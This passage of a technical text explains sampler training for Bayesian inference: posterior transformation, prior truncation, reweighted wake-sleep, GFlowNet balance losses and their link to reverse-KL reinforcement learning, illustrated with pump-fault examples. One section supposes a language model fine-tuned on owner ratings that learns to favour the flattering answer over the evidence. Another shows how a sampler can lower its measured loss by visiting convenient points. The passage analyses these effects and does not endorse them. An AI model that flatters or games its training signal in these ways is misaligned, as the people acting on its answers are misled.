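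In *Automatic Posterior Transformation*, the correction sits inside the network's prediction. Greenberg, Nonnenmacher and Macke (2019), in *Automatic Posterior Transformation for Likelihood-Free Inference*, train the combination

q(x | d) × g(x)/π(x) / Z_q(d)

to predict the simulated hypotheses, where Z_q(d) makes the total equal 1. The best combination is the biased answer, proportional to g(x) ℓ(d | x), so q by itself has to be the true posterior. This holds for every proposal, so simulations from all rounds can go into one training set. The normalizer is essential. Without it, the ratio g/π would add a constant to the loss that doesn't depend on the network, and the network would learn the biased answer as before. (The loss as printed in *Machine Learning-Informed 3+1 Sterile Neutrino Global Fits using Posterior Density Estimation* (2025), which applies the method to particle physics,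 leaves the normalizer out, presumably for brevity.)

The drawback is that Z_q(d) is a sum or integral over all hypotheses, the kind of calculation amortization was meant to avoid. Greenberg and colleagues avoid it by giving the network a short list of hypotheses for each simulated dataset and training it to assign each one a probability of having produced the data. The normalizer is then a sum over the list. If the lists cover the region where the posterior has weight, assigning the correct probabilities for every list determines the ratio between any two hypotheses there.

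"Automatic Posterior Transformation for Likelihood-Free Inference" compared the methods on a problem whose posterior consists of two crescents, using ten rounds of 1,000 simulations each. The method of Papamakarios and Murray couldn't learn the posterior's fine structure before the final round because its proposals had to be Gaussian. Multiple-choice training found both crescents, which the weighted loss failed to capture.

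The ratios between probability densities inside the prior's range don't determine the total probability there, so the network may put some probability on values outside the range, a fault known as leakage. The standard remedy is to discard draws that fall outside the range, which is simple but wasteful if most draws do.

All these corrections require knowing g(x). *A Scalable Exponential Random Graph Model* (2025) notes that the ratio can be used only if the proposal's density is tractable. Points found by an elaborate search may have no computable density, and then one can't simply divide out the search's bias toward some points.

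Another approach is to learn the likelihood from the same pairs. The network predicts data from a hypothesis, so its target for each hypothesis x is ℓ(d | x). Simulating leaking valves more often doesn't change how often a leak sets off the alarm, so the mix of hypotheses affects only how often the network trains on each one, and any proposal with enough coverage will work. Greenberg and colleagues report that this method is accurate on many problems but needs MCMC afterwards to turn the likelihood into a posterior. In their two-crescent test, MCMC had trouble moving between the crescents.

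### Truncating the prior

Recent work often avoids the ratio by cutting off part of the prior. After each round, the algorithm finds the smallest region that holds nearly all the sampler's current posterior, and draws new hypotheses from the prior restricted to that region. Inside the region, g(x)/π(x) is the same for every hypothesis, so the ordinary loss still leads to the true posterior there. *Sequential Neural Score Estimation* (2022) uses this method with diffusion models, which generate samples by gradually removing noise.

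*Simulation-based inference for neutron star pulse profile modeling* (2026) truncates the prior in each round to a region containing 99.9 per cent of the estimated posterior, and gives stability as one reason for choosing truncation. The proposals are less focused than the posterior because they still follow the prior within that region.

But the 99.9 per cent refers to the sampler's own estimate, which may be wrong. Suppose that after one round on the original pump problem, the network gives the blocked filter a probability of less than 0.1 per cent, when the true probability is 60 per cent. Truncation then removes the blocked filter from new simulations. Training on those alone would again give the worn motor 75 per cent and the power fault 25 per cent.

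The neutron-star method also keeps all earlier simulations, which protects against a bad early estimate, provided the network eventually fits them. With two rounds of equal size, the pooled pairs would imply a 40 per cent probability for the blocked filter. That is still too low, but if the network learned it, the next truncation would include the blocked filter again.

Truncation doesn't fully prevent leakage. *Two-Phase Rapid Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Simulators* (2026) explains that truncation removes the training problem that causes leakage, but the network can still give some probability to values outside the prior's range, so users have to reject any draws that fall there.

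Other work aims to reduce the computation that rounds require. *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) replaces the network with TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, which removes the need to retrain between truncations. Lyu and colleagues eliminate rounds. Their training set changes continuously as the current network helps discard simulations that no longer fit the observation and propose replacements. They report needing much less simulation and training without losing accuracy, and they apply the method to gravitational waves and gravitational lenses. One version of the method learns the biased answer and divides out the proposal. For that version, they avoid using the raw network as the proposal.

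### Weighting guesses about real data

Simulated data may differ from real data even when the hypotheses come in the right proportions. Bornschein and Bengio (2014), in *Reweighted Wake-Sleep*, therefore add a sampler update that uses real data. For a real dataset d, the sampler proposes K hypotheses, and a program gives each a weight

w = R(x) / q(x | d)

and divides it by the sum of the K weights. The update raises the log probability of each hypothesis in proportion to this normalized weight. A hypothesis that the sampler proposes twice as often as it should gets half the weight each time, so in the limit of many draws the update follows the gradient of forward KL. Unlike training on pairs from a simulator, this needs a computable R.

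With a single draw, the method breaks down. The normalized weight is w/w, which is 1 whatever R may be. The average update is then

Σ_x q(x | d) × gradient of log q(x | d) = gradient of Σ_x q(x | d) = gradient of 1 = 0

The sampler's average update is zero, so the data have no effect on average. Individual updates aren't zero, though. Each one makes the hypothesis just sampled more likely, so the sampler wanders at random. It slows down when one hypothesis dominates, because it rarely draws any other, and so it tends to stay near such states. The original wake-sleep algorithm avoids this problem because it trains its sampler only in the sleep phase.

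With two draws, R starts to matter. In the valve example, the sampler currently gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5 after an alarm. A quarter of the time, both draws are "intact", and "intact" gets all the weight because there is no "leaking" draw to compare it with. Another quarter of the time, both are "leaking", and "intact" gets no weight. In the remaining half, the weights are correct, with 0.25 on "intact" and 0.75 on "leaking". The average weight on "intact" is therefore 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. The same calculation gives the following for larger batches.

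| Draws per update | Average weight on intact | Average weight on leaking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.294 | 0.706 |
| 10 | 0.270 | 0.730 |
| 20 | 0.260 | 0.740 |
| Unlimited | 0.250 | 0.750 |

The error roughly halves when the number of draws doubles. It arises because the sum of the weights is used in place of Z, and a small batch that misses a hypothesis also leaves it out of the sum. The unnormalized weights would give an unbiased direction, but Naesseth, Lindsten and Blei (2020) point out in *Markovian Score Climbing* that they can vary so much that training converges poorly.

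With a small batch, the target in effect lies between the posterior and what the sampler already outputs. This dependence on the sampler is fairly harmless if the sampler is flexible, because the true posterior is still a resting point for any K. Once q equals the posterior, every weight equals Z, the normalized weights are all 1/K, and the average update is zero. A capacity-limited sampler never reaches that point, and the bias can change its final answer. Even a flexible sampler may stop proposing a hypothesis during training.

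### How much the bias matters in practice

Bornschein and Bengio trained models of handwritten digits with five draws per update and estimated the log-likelihood of test images (higher is better). They got −93.4 when they trained the sampler only on the model's own simulations, −92.8 when they used only weighted guesses about real images, and −91.9 with both. Leaving the sampler untrained gave −171.4, so training it with either update mattered far more here than the choice between them. The score measures the generative model, which they trained at the same time, so it is only indirect evidence about the sampler.

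Le, Kosiorek and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Reweighted Wake-Sleep for Models with Stochastic Control Flow*, found cases where the choice matters more, though the better option varies. One task was to recover the grammatical structure of sentences such as "astronomers saw stars with telescopes". They tried 2, 5, 10 and 20 draws. Training on simulated sentences worked best and improved with more draws, while weighted guesses improved only slightly. The sampler's guesses rarely matched the real sentence, so most batches contained no good guesses and the weights were extremely biased. Some runs in every condition failed to finish within 100 hours, so the comparison rests on about six of ten runs for each of these two methods.

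Le and colleagues' other example shows how a sampler can lose hypotheses. Data come from 20 overlapping clusters, numbered 0 to 19, and the sampler has to infer which cluster produced a given number. Higher clusters are more probable in the true model, with the top one nearly five times as probable as the bottom one, but training started from a model that gave the higher clusters exponentially small probabilities. With two draws, training on simulations produced a model that used only clusters 0 to 9, and training on weighted guesses produced one that used only clusters 0 to 14. The generative model was learning from the sampler's guesses, so a cluster missing from the guesses also disappeared from the model. With many draws, training on weighted guesses recovered all the clusters, while training on simulations still lost some. When the starting model gave all clusters equal probability,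 training on simulations did better.

Changing the proposal fixed the two-draw case. With probability 0.2, a draw is made uniformly from the clusters, and the weights account for this. Every cluster then has at least a 1 per cent chance on each draw, even if the sampler gives it a much lower probability. This version outperformed all the others with few draws and did about as well as ordinary weighted guesses with many.

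Naesseth and colleagues remove the bias without needing large batches. Their method keeps one hypothesis from the previous update and batches it with new draws from the sampler. It picks one member of the batch with probability proportional to its weight, trains the sampler on that hypothesis, and keeps it for the next update. This is a form of MCMC, so over a long run the retained hypotheses follow the true posterior.

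The valve example shows why two candidates are now enough. The sampler proposes each hypothesis half the time, so the chance of switching from "intact" to "leaking" is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, and the chance of switching back is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The process therefore spends 0.125/(0.125 + 0.375), or a quarter, of its time on "intact". This is the correct share, whereas independent batches of two gave 0.375. The extra computation is negligible. Naesseth and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, the sampler converges to a local optimum of forward KL.

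They tested this by fitting a symmetric bell curve to a lopsided posterior, so the sampler couldn't be exact. The best fit by forward KL has the same mean and standard deviation as the posterior, 2.06 and 1.25. With two candidates per update, their method reached these values, but training with normalized weights produced a curve that was too narrow. This is a problem because people often choose forward KL to avoid understating uncertainty.

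Predictions suffered much less. On three standard classification datasets, the average error rates over 100 random splits were nearly identical.

| Dataset | Normalized weights | Retained hypothesis, sampler's proposals | Retained hypothesis, prior's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pima | 0.229 | 0.227 | 0.456 |
| Ionos | 0.115 | 0.117 | 0.182 |
| Heart | 0.163 | 0.160 | 0.342 |

On the Heart data, normalized weights visibly biased the parameter estimates when batches were small, but hardly changed the predictions. Drawing candidates from the prior instead of the sampler had a much larger effect, shown in the last column. It roughly doubled the error on two of the datasets, although the target posterior is the same in both columns. In these tests, training was far more effective when candidates came from the sampler, as long as the weights and the retained hypothesis corrected for which candidates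 it drew.

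## How do variational methods and GFlowNets learn from points they choose?

Variational methods, unlike weighted guesses and retained hypotheses, don't correct for the sampler's own preferences before each update. They draw hypotheses from the current sampler, compute R for each one, and adjust the sampler to reduce reverse KL, which is an average over those same draws. GFlowNets instead reduce a squared error, and can learn from draws from any source. In both cases R is fixed in advance and easy to compute for any finished hypothesis. Under common conditions the two methods' average updates are the same, even though the first seems to maximize a score and the second to fit known numbers.

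### The reverse-KL gradient

Let c(x) = log q(x) − log R(x). Reverse KL is the average of c over the sampler's draws, plus log Z. Changing the sampler's parameters changes both the probabilities of the draws and c itself, so the gradient has two parts:

gradient of reverse KL = Σ c(x) × gradient of q(x) + Σ q(x) × gradient of log q(x)

The second sum is zero, as it was for weighted guesses with a single draw, and log Z drops out too. Since the gradient of q is q times the gradient of log q, this leaves

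gradient of reverse KL = E[c(x) × gradient of log q(x)]

A program can estimate this from the sampler's draws and their R values. In the notation of Dall'Antonia and colleagues, the direct term E[gradient of L] is zero here, so the whole gradient comes from the score term. Software that differentiates c only at the sampled points therefore computes a gradient estimate that averages zero. *f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) reports that many open-source programs for training language models made this mistake with their KL penalties.

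In the original pump problem, R is 6 for the blocked filter, 3 for the worn motor and 1 for the power fault, and the untrained sampler gives each explanation a probability of 1/3. If the network produces a score for each explanation, then exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities, the gradient for each score is q(x) times c(x) minus its average, or q(x)(c(x) − average c). Per unit of learning rate, one step of gradient descent changes the scores by +0.276 for the blocked filter, +0.045 for the worn motor and −0.321 for the power fault. The motor's score rises slightly even though its probability is already a little above its target, because the power fault's probability is much further above its target.

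Updates from single draws are much noisier than this average. The three values of c (−2.89, −2.20 and −1.10) are all negative, so each update raises the score of whichever explanation was drawn, including the power fault. The standard remedy is to subtract a constant, called a baseline, from c. This doesn't change the average update, because the average of the gradient of log q is zero. If the baseline is the average of c, −2.06, drawing the power fault lowers its score, and the variance of a one-draw update falls from 3.02 to 0.18.

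### Building a hypothesis in steps

A network can't hold a separate score for each of 4 × 10^18 graphs, so a GFlowNet makes a series of small choices, such as which edge to add next. The partly built objects are called states, the probabilities of the choices form the forward policy (P_F), and the sequence of states from start to finish is a trajectory.

Suppose the engineer replaces the power fault with the possibility that both the filter and the motor have failed, which also has an R of 1. The sampler starts with an empty list, adds one of the two parts, and then either stops or adds the other. Once both are on the list, it must stop. The finished hypotheses are filter only, motor only and both, with R values of 6, 3 and 1.

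Two trajectories lead to "both", since either part can come first, and the probability of "both" is the sum of their probabilities. For larger objects the number of trajectories can grow exponentially, so this sum becomes as hard to compute as Z. GFlowNets avoid computing it by using a backward policy, P_B, which gives the probability of each possible last step, given the state it led to. A simple choice is to make all the possible last steps equally likely, so that each of the two trajectories to "both" gets half of its R.

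*Trajectory balance* (Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) compares the method to water running through pipes. The amount of water that reaches a finished object should equal its R. The object "both" receives 1 unit, split equally between the "filter" and "motor" states when working backwards. The "filter" state therefore has to carry 6.5 units, 6 for the hypothesis that stops there and 0.5 for the one that goes on to "both". The "motor" state carries 3.5, and the empty list carries 10, which is Z. A correct sampler therefore adds the filter first with probability 0.65, and then stops with probability 6/6.5, or 0.923.

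### Three losses and one residual

The network has to learn these flows, and there are three standard losses for training it. In these losses, F is a learned flow, s → s′ is one step, and τ is a trajectory that ends in x.

flow matching, at a state s: [log (total flow into s / total flow out of s)]²

detailed balance, at a step s → s′: [log (F(s) P_F(s′ | s) / (F(s′) P_B(s | s′)))]²

trajectory balance, on a whole trajectory: [log (Z_θ P_F(τ) / (R(x) P_B(τ | x)))]²

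In flow matching and detailed balance, R(x) replaces the learned flow when x is a finished object. Z_θ is a single learned number that estimates Z. P_F(τ) is the product of the forward probabilities along the trajectory τ, and P_B(τ | x) is the product of the backward probabilities.

Suppose an untrained network gives the available options equal probability at each step, and its initial estimate Z_θ is 8. The trajectory "filter, motor, stop" has forward probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, so the forward side is 8 × 0.25 = 2. The backward side is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The residual is log(2/0.5) = 1.386, and the loss is its square, 1.92. The positive residual means the sampler follows this trajectory too often for the current Z_θ, so the update makes it less likely. The same calculation applies to the other three trajectories.

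| Trajectory | Forward side | Backward side | Residual | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, stop | 2 | 6 | −1.099 | 1.21 |
| Motor, stop | 2 | 3 | −0.405 | 0.16 |
| Filter, motor, stop | 2 | 0.5 | 1.386 | 1.92 |
| Motor, filter, stop | 2 | 0.5 | 1.386 | 1.92 |

### What stays fixed and what moves

R(x) never changes in any of these losses, and a uniform backward policy doesn't change either. Much of the rest does.

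In trajectory balance, Z_θ is learned, so it changes during training. When Z_θ is 8, the loss pushes the four trajectory probabilities towards 0.75, 0.375, 0.0625 and 0.0625. These add up to 1.25, so no sampler could match them all, but their ratios are correct whatever the value of Z_θ. The value Z_θ moves towards depends on the sampler. The four residuals average 0.32, so the first on-policy updates lower Z_θ, taking it further from the true value of 10. If the sampler were frozen, Z_θ would settle at 5.8. In general, log Z_θ settles at log Z minus the reverse KL between the sampler's trajectory distribution and the correct one, so Z_θ approaches the true value only as the sampler improves.

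In flow matching and detailed balance, the flows through unfinished states also change during training. At the step from the empty list to "filter", the correct flow is 6.5. If the network currently estimates 2, detailed balance compares the forward side with 2 and pulls the two sides together. R enters only at the last step, so for an object that takes 20 steps to build, 19 of the 20 comparisons involve only numbers that the network supplies. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this bootstrapping. Information about R has to pass backwards through the states. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues give this as their reason for introducing trajectory balance, in which every comparison includes R.

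A stop-gradient can temporarily fix the bootstrapped targets. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) takes the flow at the next state from a frozen copy of the network and refreshes the copy periodically. Each refresh still changes the target according to what the network has learned.

The backward policy changes during training if the network learns it too. Gritsaev, Morozov and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization*, train it to give high probability to the trajectories that the sampler followed, then train the sampler against the updated version. Suppose 90 per cent of the sampler's trajectories to "both" start with the filter. The backward policy then learns shares of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.5 and 0.5, the target flow through the "filter" state rises from 6.5 to 6.9,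 and the target probability of adding the filter first rises from 0.65 to 0.69. So the sampler's own trajectories change its targets, even though R is fixed and nobody acts on its output. These changes affect only the route to "both", whose right probability is still 0.1 because the two shares still add up to 1. Niu, Wu and Qian (2026) note in *Evaluating GFlowNet from Partial Episodes for Stable and Flexible Policy-Based Training* that any backward policy gives the same distribution over finished objects.

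Moving targets can make training slower or less stable. Tiapkin and colleagues suggest viewing a learned backward policy as a player in a game who picks the rewards while the sampler tries to do well under them. Learning the backward policy often speeds up training in practice, but Gritsaev and colleagues point out that using the same reinforcement-learning objective for it as for the sampler can fail to help or even slow training down.

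Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* that training can converge while the sampling distribution and backward policy change. If the sampling distribution changes in a controlled way and the backward policy is fixed or trained on the same loss, the expected loss after T updates is at most a term proportional to 1/T plus a floor set by the network's limitations. If a separate rule updates the backward policy, its changes must shrink fast enough during training. The results assume smoothness, and a guarantee about samples also requires good coverage.

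### Why exact balance gives the right answer

A network that trains towards its own estimates could conceivably settle on estimates that agree with each other but are wrong. In the bank example, three different forecasts would each have come true. A GFlowNet that satisfies balance exactly everywhere cannot settle on consistent but wrong estimates.

For trajectory balance, the proof by Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues takes one sum. If the loss is zero on every trajectory, then Z_θ P_F(τ) = R(x) P_B(τ | x) for each of them. Add this up over all trajectories that end in x. The backward probabilities add up to 1, because every finished object has some history, so

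Z_θ × (probability that the sampler produces x) = R(x)

Summing over x then gives Z_θ = Z, so the sampler produces x with probability R(x)/Z. This holds for any backward policy.

For the other two losses, one can work backwards from the finished objects. R fixes the flow into each of them. The backward policy then fixes the flow along each step that leads to "both", which fixes the flows through "filter" and "motor", and so on back to the start. The graph has no loops, so no estimate depends on itself. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) proves in general that the flows into finished objects and a backward policy together determine every other flow. With a learned backward policy, many sets of flows are possible, but all of them produce finished objects in the right proportions.

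The guarantees require balance to hold everywhere, but training can enforce it only on the points it samples. The training distribution must therefore have full support, meaning that it gives positive probability to every point where the loss must be zero. Deleu states that detailed balance requires coverage of every step, including the final ones, while trajectory balance requires coverage of every complete trajectory. The network must also be flexible enough to reach zero loss. The sampler that had stopped proposing the blocked filter could settle at Z = 4 because on-policy training no longer had full support. Even with full support, a finite run on a large graph visits only a tiny fraction of the trajectories, so the network has to generalize to the rest.

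### Two methods with the same average update

Hold the backward policy fixed, and let

c(τ) = log P_F(τ) − log [R(x) P_B(τ | x)]

The trajectory-balance loss is then (log Z_θ + c(τ))². Only log P_F depends on the forward policy's parameters, so the gradient on one trajectory is 2 (log Z_θ + c(τ)) times the gradient of log P_F(τ). If the trajectories come from the current sampler, the average is

E[gradient of loss] = 2 log Z_θ × E[gradient of log P_F(τ)] + 2 E[c(τ) × gradient of log P_F(τ)]

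The first term is zero for any Z_θ, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. The second is twice the gradient of the reverse KL between the sampler's distribution over trajectories and the correct one. This KL is at least as large as the KL between the corresponding distributions over finished objects, so reducing it to zero also makes the sampler's distribution over finished objects correct.

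*GFlowNets and Variational Inference* (2022) proves this equivalence for a broad class of losses and shows that the negative logarithm of the learned Z acts as a baseline. Updating log Z_θ by gradient descent is the same as keeping a running average of c, which is a common baseline in variational methods. With on-policy training, a bad estimate of Z therefore makes the updates noisy without changing their average.

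The equivalence holds only with the stop-gradient that GFlowNet training normally applies to the sampling distribution. In *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets*, da Silva, de Souza da Silva and Mesquita (2024) extend the result to continuous objects, but they write it as the gradient of the whole average loss. Taken literally, that gradient would include the sampler's effect on which trajectories are visited, so the two sides would no longer be equal.

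It also covers only the forward policy. When the backward policy is learned, the Z term in its gradient multiplies the average gradient of log P_B over trajectories drawn from P_F. That average is generally not zero, so an error in Z_θ changes the backward policy's average update.

The reverse KL gradient comes entirely from the score term, which accounts for how the parameters affect the draws. Trajectory balance ignores that term and corrects errors at the points it is given. Yet their average on-policy updates are the same vector, up to a factor of two, so one can't tell from such an update whether the programmer meant to fit fixed values or shift the sampler towards better draws.

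### Maximizing log R with an entropy bonus

Reinforcement learning usually trains a policy to get the highest average reward. In the entropy-regularized version, the policy also gets a bonus for randomness, measured by entropy, the average of −log q(x). For a sampler that picks a hypothesis in one step, rearranging the formula for reverse KL gives

average log R + entropy = log Z − reverse KL

So a sampler that maximizes log R plus entropy is minimizing reverse KL. For the original pump problem:

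| Sampler's probabilities (filter / motor / power) | Average log R | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 each | 0.964 | 1.099 | 2.062 |
| 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 1.405 | 0.898 | 2.303 |
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 1.792 | 0 | 1.792 |

The posterior gets the highest total, which is log Z. Without the entropy bonus, the best sampler would always choose the filter. With half the bonus, the optimum would be proportional to R squared, and the filter's probability would be 78 per cent.

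If the only reward is log R at the end, the optimal sampler produces x in proportion to R(x) times the number of trajectories that lead to it. In the two-fault example, "both" would get 2/11, or 18 per cent, instead of 10 per cent. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that adding a reward of log P_B at each step removes this bias for any graph without loops. This requires an entropy weight of exactly 1 and no discounting of later rewards. The optimal value of each state is then the logarithm of its flow.

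This gives each GFlowNet loss a counterpart in reinforcement learning. On-policy trajectory balance is a policy-gradient method with log Z_θ as its baseline. Detailed balance is a form of soft Q-learning, which trains estimates of future reward on other estimates one step ahead. Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling*, use the connection to explain why proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, collapsed onto a few objects when the first GFlowNet paper tried it. That version of PPO had no step rewards. Zykova-Myzina and colleagues write that it also had no entropy bonus, which would make its optimum the single object with the highest R. Tiapkin and colleagues write that it had an entropy bonus with a weight below 1, but in either case its optimum was not the posterior.

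### What R measures

If regression to fixed values and reinforcement give a sampler the same average update, describing its training as one or the other doesn't show how safe the result is. What R measures and where it comes from are more informative.

Fawkes and Hartford show how close the two uses are. Developers often fine-tune a language model to get a high reward r while staying close to a reference model. The optimum of that objective is proportional to

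reference probability × exp(r/β)

where β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model to the reference. If the reference is a prior, r is the log-likelihood of some fixed data and β is 1, this expression is prior times likelihood, and the fine-tuned model is an ordinary posterior sampler.

Suppose r is instead a rating from the pump's owners, who like to hear that the power company is at fault. They give 2 to the power fault and 0 to the others. With the same prior of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the target for the power fault becomes 88 per cent. The loss, code and gradient formula haven't changed, and the targets are just as fixed. But the sampler now learns to favor the answer the owners like, and the sensor readings no longer affect the target. If R rewarded what happened after people acted on the answers, the same algorithm would select answers for their consequences, which Bengio and colleagues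 ban.

R also has to stay independent of the sampler. The Kimi language models, as Fawkes and Hartford describe them, use a squared loss of this kind, with the model that generated the training text as the reference. If each round's model reached its optimum and became the next round's reference, the reward would be counted again in every round. The power fault's probability would be 88 per cent after one round and 98 after two, by the same arithmetic as counting one alarm three times. A developer who aims to raise reward may want this, but it wouldn't be Bayesian inference even if r were a log-likelihood.

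### Training on other points

The equivalence fails when the trajectories come from anywhere but the current sampler, because the Z term no longer averages to zero. The table shows how much this can matter in the original pump problem when the sampler gives each explanation a probability of 1/3. It compares on-policy training with training that spends 90 per cent of its visits on the motor and 5 per cent on each of the others. The entries are average changes in the raw scores for the squared loss, per unit of learning rate.

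| Learned Z | On-policy (filter / motor / power) | 90 per cent of visits to the motor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.55 / +0.09 / −0.64 | −1.16 / +2.50 / −1.34 |
| 10 | +0.55 / +0.09 / −0.64 | +0.14 / −0.11 / −0.04 |
| 1,000 | +0.55 / +0.09 / −0.64 | +2.75 / −5.33 / +2.57 |

The learned Z_θ has no effect on the average update in on-policy training, but largely determines it in off-policy training. When Z_θ is 1, every explanation's probability seems too low, and the motor gets most of the increase because it gets most of the visits. The filter's score falls even though its probability is far below the target. When Z_θ is correct, all three scores move in the right direction, but the filter's score rises much more slowly than it does on-policy.

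These distortions are temporary if training succeeds, because Z_θ is also being learned and zero loss at all three explanations still requires the true Z and the true posterior. Off-policy trajectory balance therefore changes the updates during training but not the solution. If the sampler can't reach zero loss, the choice of training points may also change the distribution it ends up with.

Variational methods can instead preserve the path by multiplying each off-policy draw by an importance weight, which is the sampler's probability for the draw divided by the probability that training drew it. The average is then the reverse-KL gradient again, but uneven weights add noise, as they did in the valve example. Trajectory balance needs no weights. Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues consider this its main advantage over variational methods, and it did better in their experiments when the posterior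 had many separate peaks.

### Where the methods stand in 2026

For some years, choosing trajectory balance also meant choosing reverse KL, at least on-policy. Fawkes and Hartford remove that restriction. Let Δ be log q(x) minus the log of the target probability. They give a recipe that turns any member of a large family of divergences into a loss on Δ, with the same two properties as the squared loss: its average on-policy gradient is that of the chosen divergence, and its minimum off-policy is still the target, provided that training covers every point to which the target gives positive probability. For reverse KL, the recipe gives Δ²/2. For forward KL, it gives

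Δ + exp(−Δ) − 1

The forward-KL loss puts more pressure on the sampler than the squared loss does to raise probabilities that are too low, but only for hypotheses that training has already visited. If the sampler's probability is too low by a factor of 7.4, so that Δ is −2, the squared loss is 2 and the forward-KL loss is 4.4. If it is too high by the same factor, the losses are 2 and 1.1.

Recent work by Zykova-Myzina and colleagues starts from reinforcement learning. They adapt PPO, which collects a batch of trajectories and uses it for several updates, while limiting how much the policy can benefit from each. They argue that trajectory balance trains inefficiently while its estimate of Z is poor, whereas a policy gradient needs only the current sampler's average reward, which can be estimated from that sampler's own trajectories. They report faster convergence than with the standard GFlowNet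 losses on tasks that include building molecules.

Whether the target moves also depends on which terms count as the reward. *GFlowNet Training by Policy Gradients* (2024) scores each step by log(P_F/P_B), which training tries to minimize. This score changes whenever the sampler P_F does. Zykova-Myzina and colleagues use log P_B as the reward and treat −log P_F as an entropy bonus, so the reward is fixed once the backward policy P_B is. Both versions have the same objective and the same on-policy gradient. But PPO reuses each batch after the sampler has changed, and if it also reuses rewards computed with the old P_F, it loses part of the entropy bonus. Zykova-Myzina and colleagues restore that part with a KL term of weight 1.

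Niu and colleagues connect the two families through an evaluator, a network that estimates how well the current sampler will do from each state onwards. Its correct output is the logarithm of the state's true flow minus the sampler's remaining KL from that state. In the two-fault example, the untrained sampler chooses each option at "filter" with equal probability. The log flow there is 1.87 and the remaining KL is 0.63, so the evaluator should output 1.24. This target is designed to change with the sampler, and it equals the log flow only when the sampler is correct. Niu and colleagues train the evaluator with a balance loss over parts of trajectories, which lets policy-gradient training use a learned backward policy and trajectories collected off-policy.

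## Does a sampler gain by visiting convenient points?

On-policy training measures error only at the hypotheses the sampler proposes. A sampler could therefore lower its average loss without learning anything, by proposing more of the hypotheses whose probabilities it already has nearly right. Whether training favours this depends on how the program computes each update and how developers choose among the samplers they have trained.

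### Two ways to lower an average

Write μ_θ(x) for the share of visits that go to point x when the network's parameters are θ, and L_θ(x) for the loss there. The average loss and its gradient are

J(θ) = Σ μ_θ(x) L_θ(x)

gradient of J = Σ μ_θ(x) × gradient of L_θ(x) + Σ L_θ(x) × gradient of μ_θ(x)

The first sum, the correction term, improves the answers at visited points. The second is the score term from Dall'Antonia and colleagues, which moves visits towards points where the loss is already low.

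Suppose the engineer rules out the worn motor. That leaves the blocked filter, with an R of 6, and the power fault, with an R of 1, so their posterior probabilities are 85.7 and 14.3 per cent. If Z is known, a sampler that gives them 94.75 and 5.25 per cent has a squared log error of 0.01 at the filter and 1 at the power fault. The average loss would be 0.505 if the visits were split evenly, but 0.02 if 99 per cent of them went to the filter, even though the sampler's probabilities would be the same.

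In on-policy training, the visited points are the sampler's own draws, so the average is 0.062. The filter's log-odds should fall. Per unit of learning rate, the correction term lowers them by 0.110, but the score term raises them by 0.049, which cancels almost half the correction.

The conflict gets worse as the power fault gets rarer. Once the fault's probability drops below 1.7 per cent, the score term dominates, and descending the full gradient would push the sampler's probability of proposing the fault to zero. A sampler that proposes only the filter has an average loss of 0.024, and although the posterior's loss is zero, the loss would have to rise to 0.095 on the way there, so gradient descent would keep proposing only the filter.

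### Dropping the score term

The stop-gradient in standard GFlowNet training prevents this problem, both on-policy and off-policy. In the two-hypothesis example, the remaining update always points towards the posterior.

The score term does harm here but not in reverse KL, whose gradient consists only of that term, because squaring removes the sign of log(q/p). Reverse KL averages log(q/p), which is +0.10 at the filter and −1.00 at the power fault. Moving visits towards the lower value means proposing the power fault more often, which is right. Squaring turns these numbers into 0.01 and 1, so a low value now marks an accurate answer instead of a neglected hypothesis.

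Some training schemes, such as prioritized replay, do the opposite by storing past points and revisiting those with high losses more often. If prioritized replay picked from this sampler's past draws in proportion to their loss, the power fault's share of the updates would rise from 5 to 85 per cent, and the correction to the log-odds would be about 15 times as large. The same sampler would have an average loss of 0.85 on the replayed points, compared with 0.06 on its own draws.

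Even without the score term, the points visited on-policy change, because the updated network generates the next batch. Hu and colleagues note that this can partly offset a successful step. As the sampler in the example improves, it visits the difficult power fault more often, so the measured loss falls only 55 per cent as fast as it would with fixed visits. Below the 1.7 per cent mark, the measured loss rises even as the sampler improves.

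Their proof that training still converges requires

ρ = C K / √λ < 1

where C is how strongly the loss reacts to changes in the sampling distribution, K is how far that distribution's parameters move per training step, and λ is how clearly errors show up in the gradient. Copying each update straight into the sampler gives K = 1. Drawing three quarters of every batch from a fixed replay set halves C, although it also changes λ and the coverage, which have to be worked out again. Nobody can simply read these constants off a neural network, and Hu and colleagues leave checking them in practice to future work.

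### Stable and optimal predictors

The same two terms appear in the study of forecasts that affect their own outcomes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, consider models whose deployment changes the data they meet. They call a model's average loss on the data that it brings about its performative risk. With μ_θ as the data, this is J(θ). They then define two kinds of solution:

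- θ* is performatively optimal if it minimizes Σ μ_θ(x) L_θ(x) over θ;
- θ* is performatively stable if it minimizes Σ μ_θ*(x) L_θ(x) over θ.

A model θ* is stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data that θ* produces. Retraining a stable model on its own data therefore returns the same model. A model is optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that it would itself produce.

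A biased-coin example from their paper shows the difference between the two. A feature is either +1 or −1, and the model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θ when the feature is +1 and 1/2 − θ when it is −1. The forecast also influences the coin. With one choice of their constants, the true probability of heads is 0.7 + 0.2θ when the feature is +1 and 0.3 − 0.2θ when it is −1.

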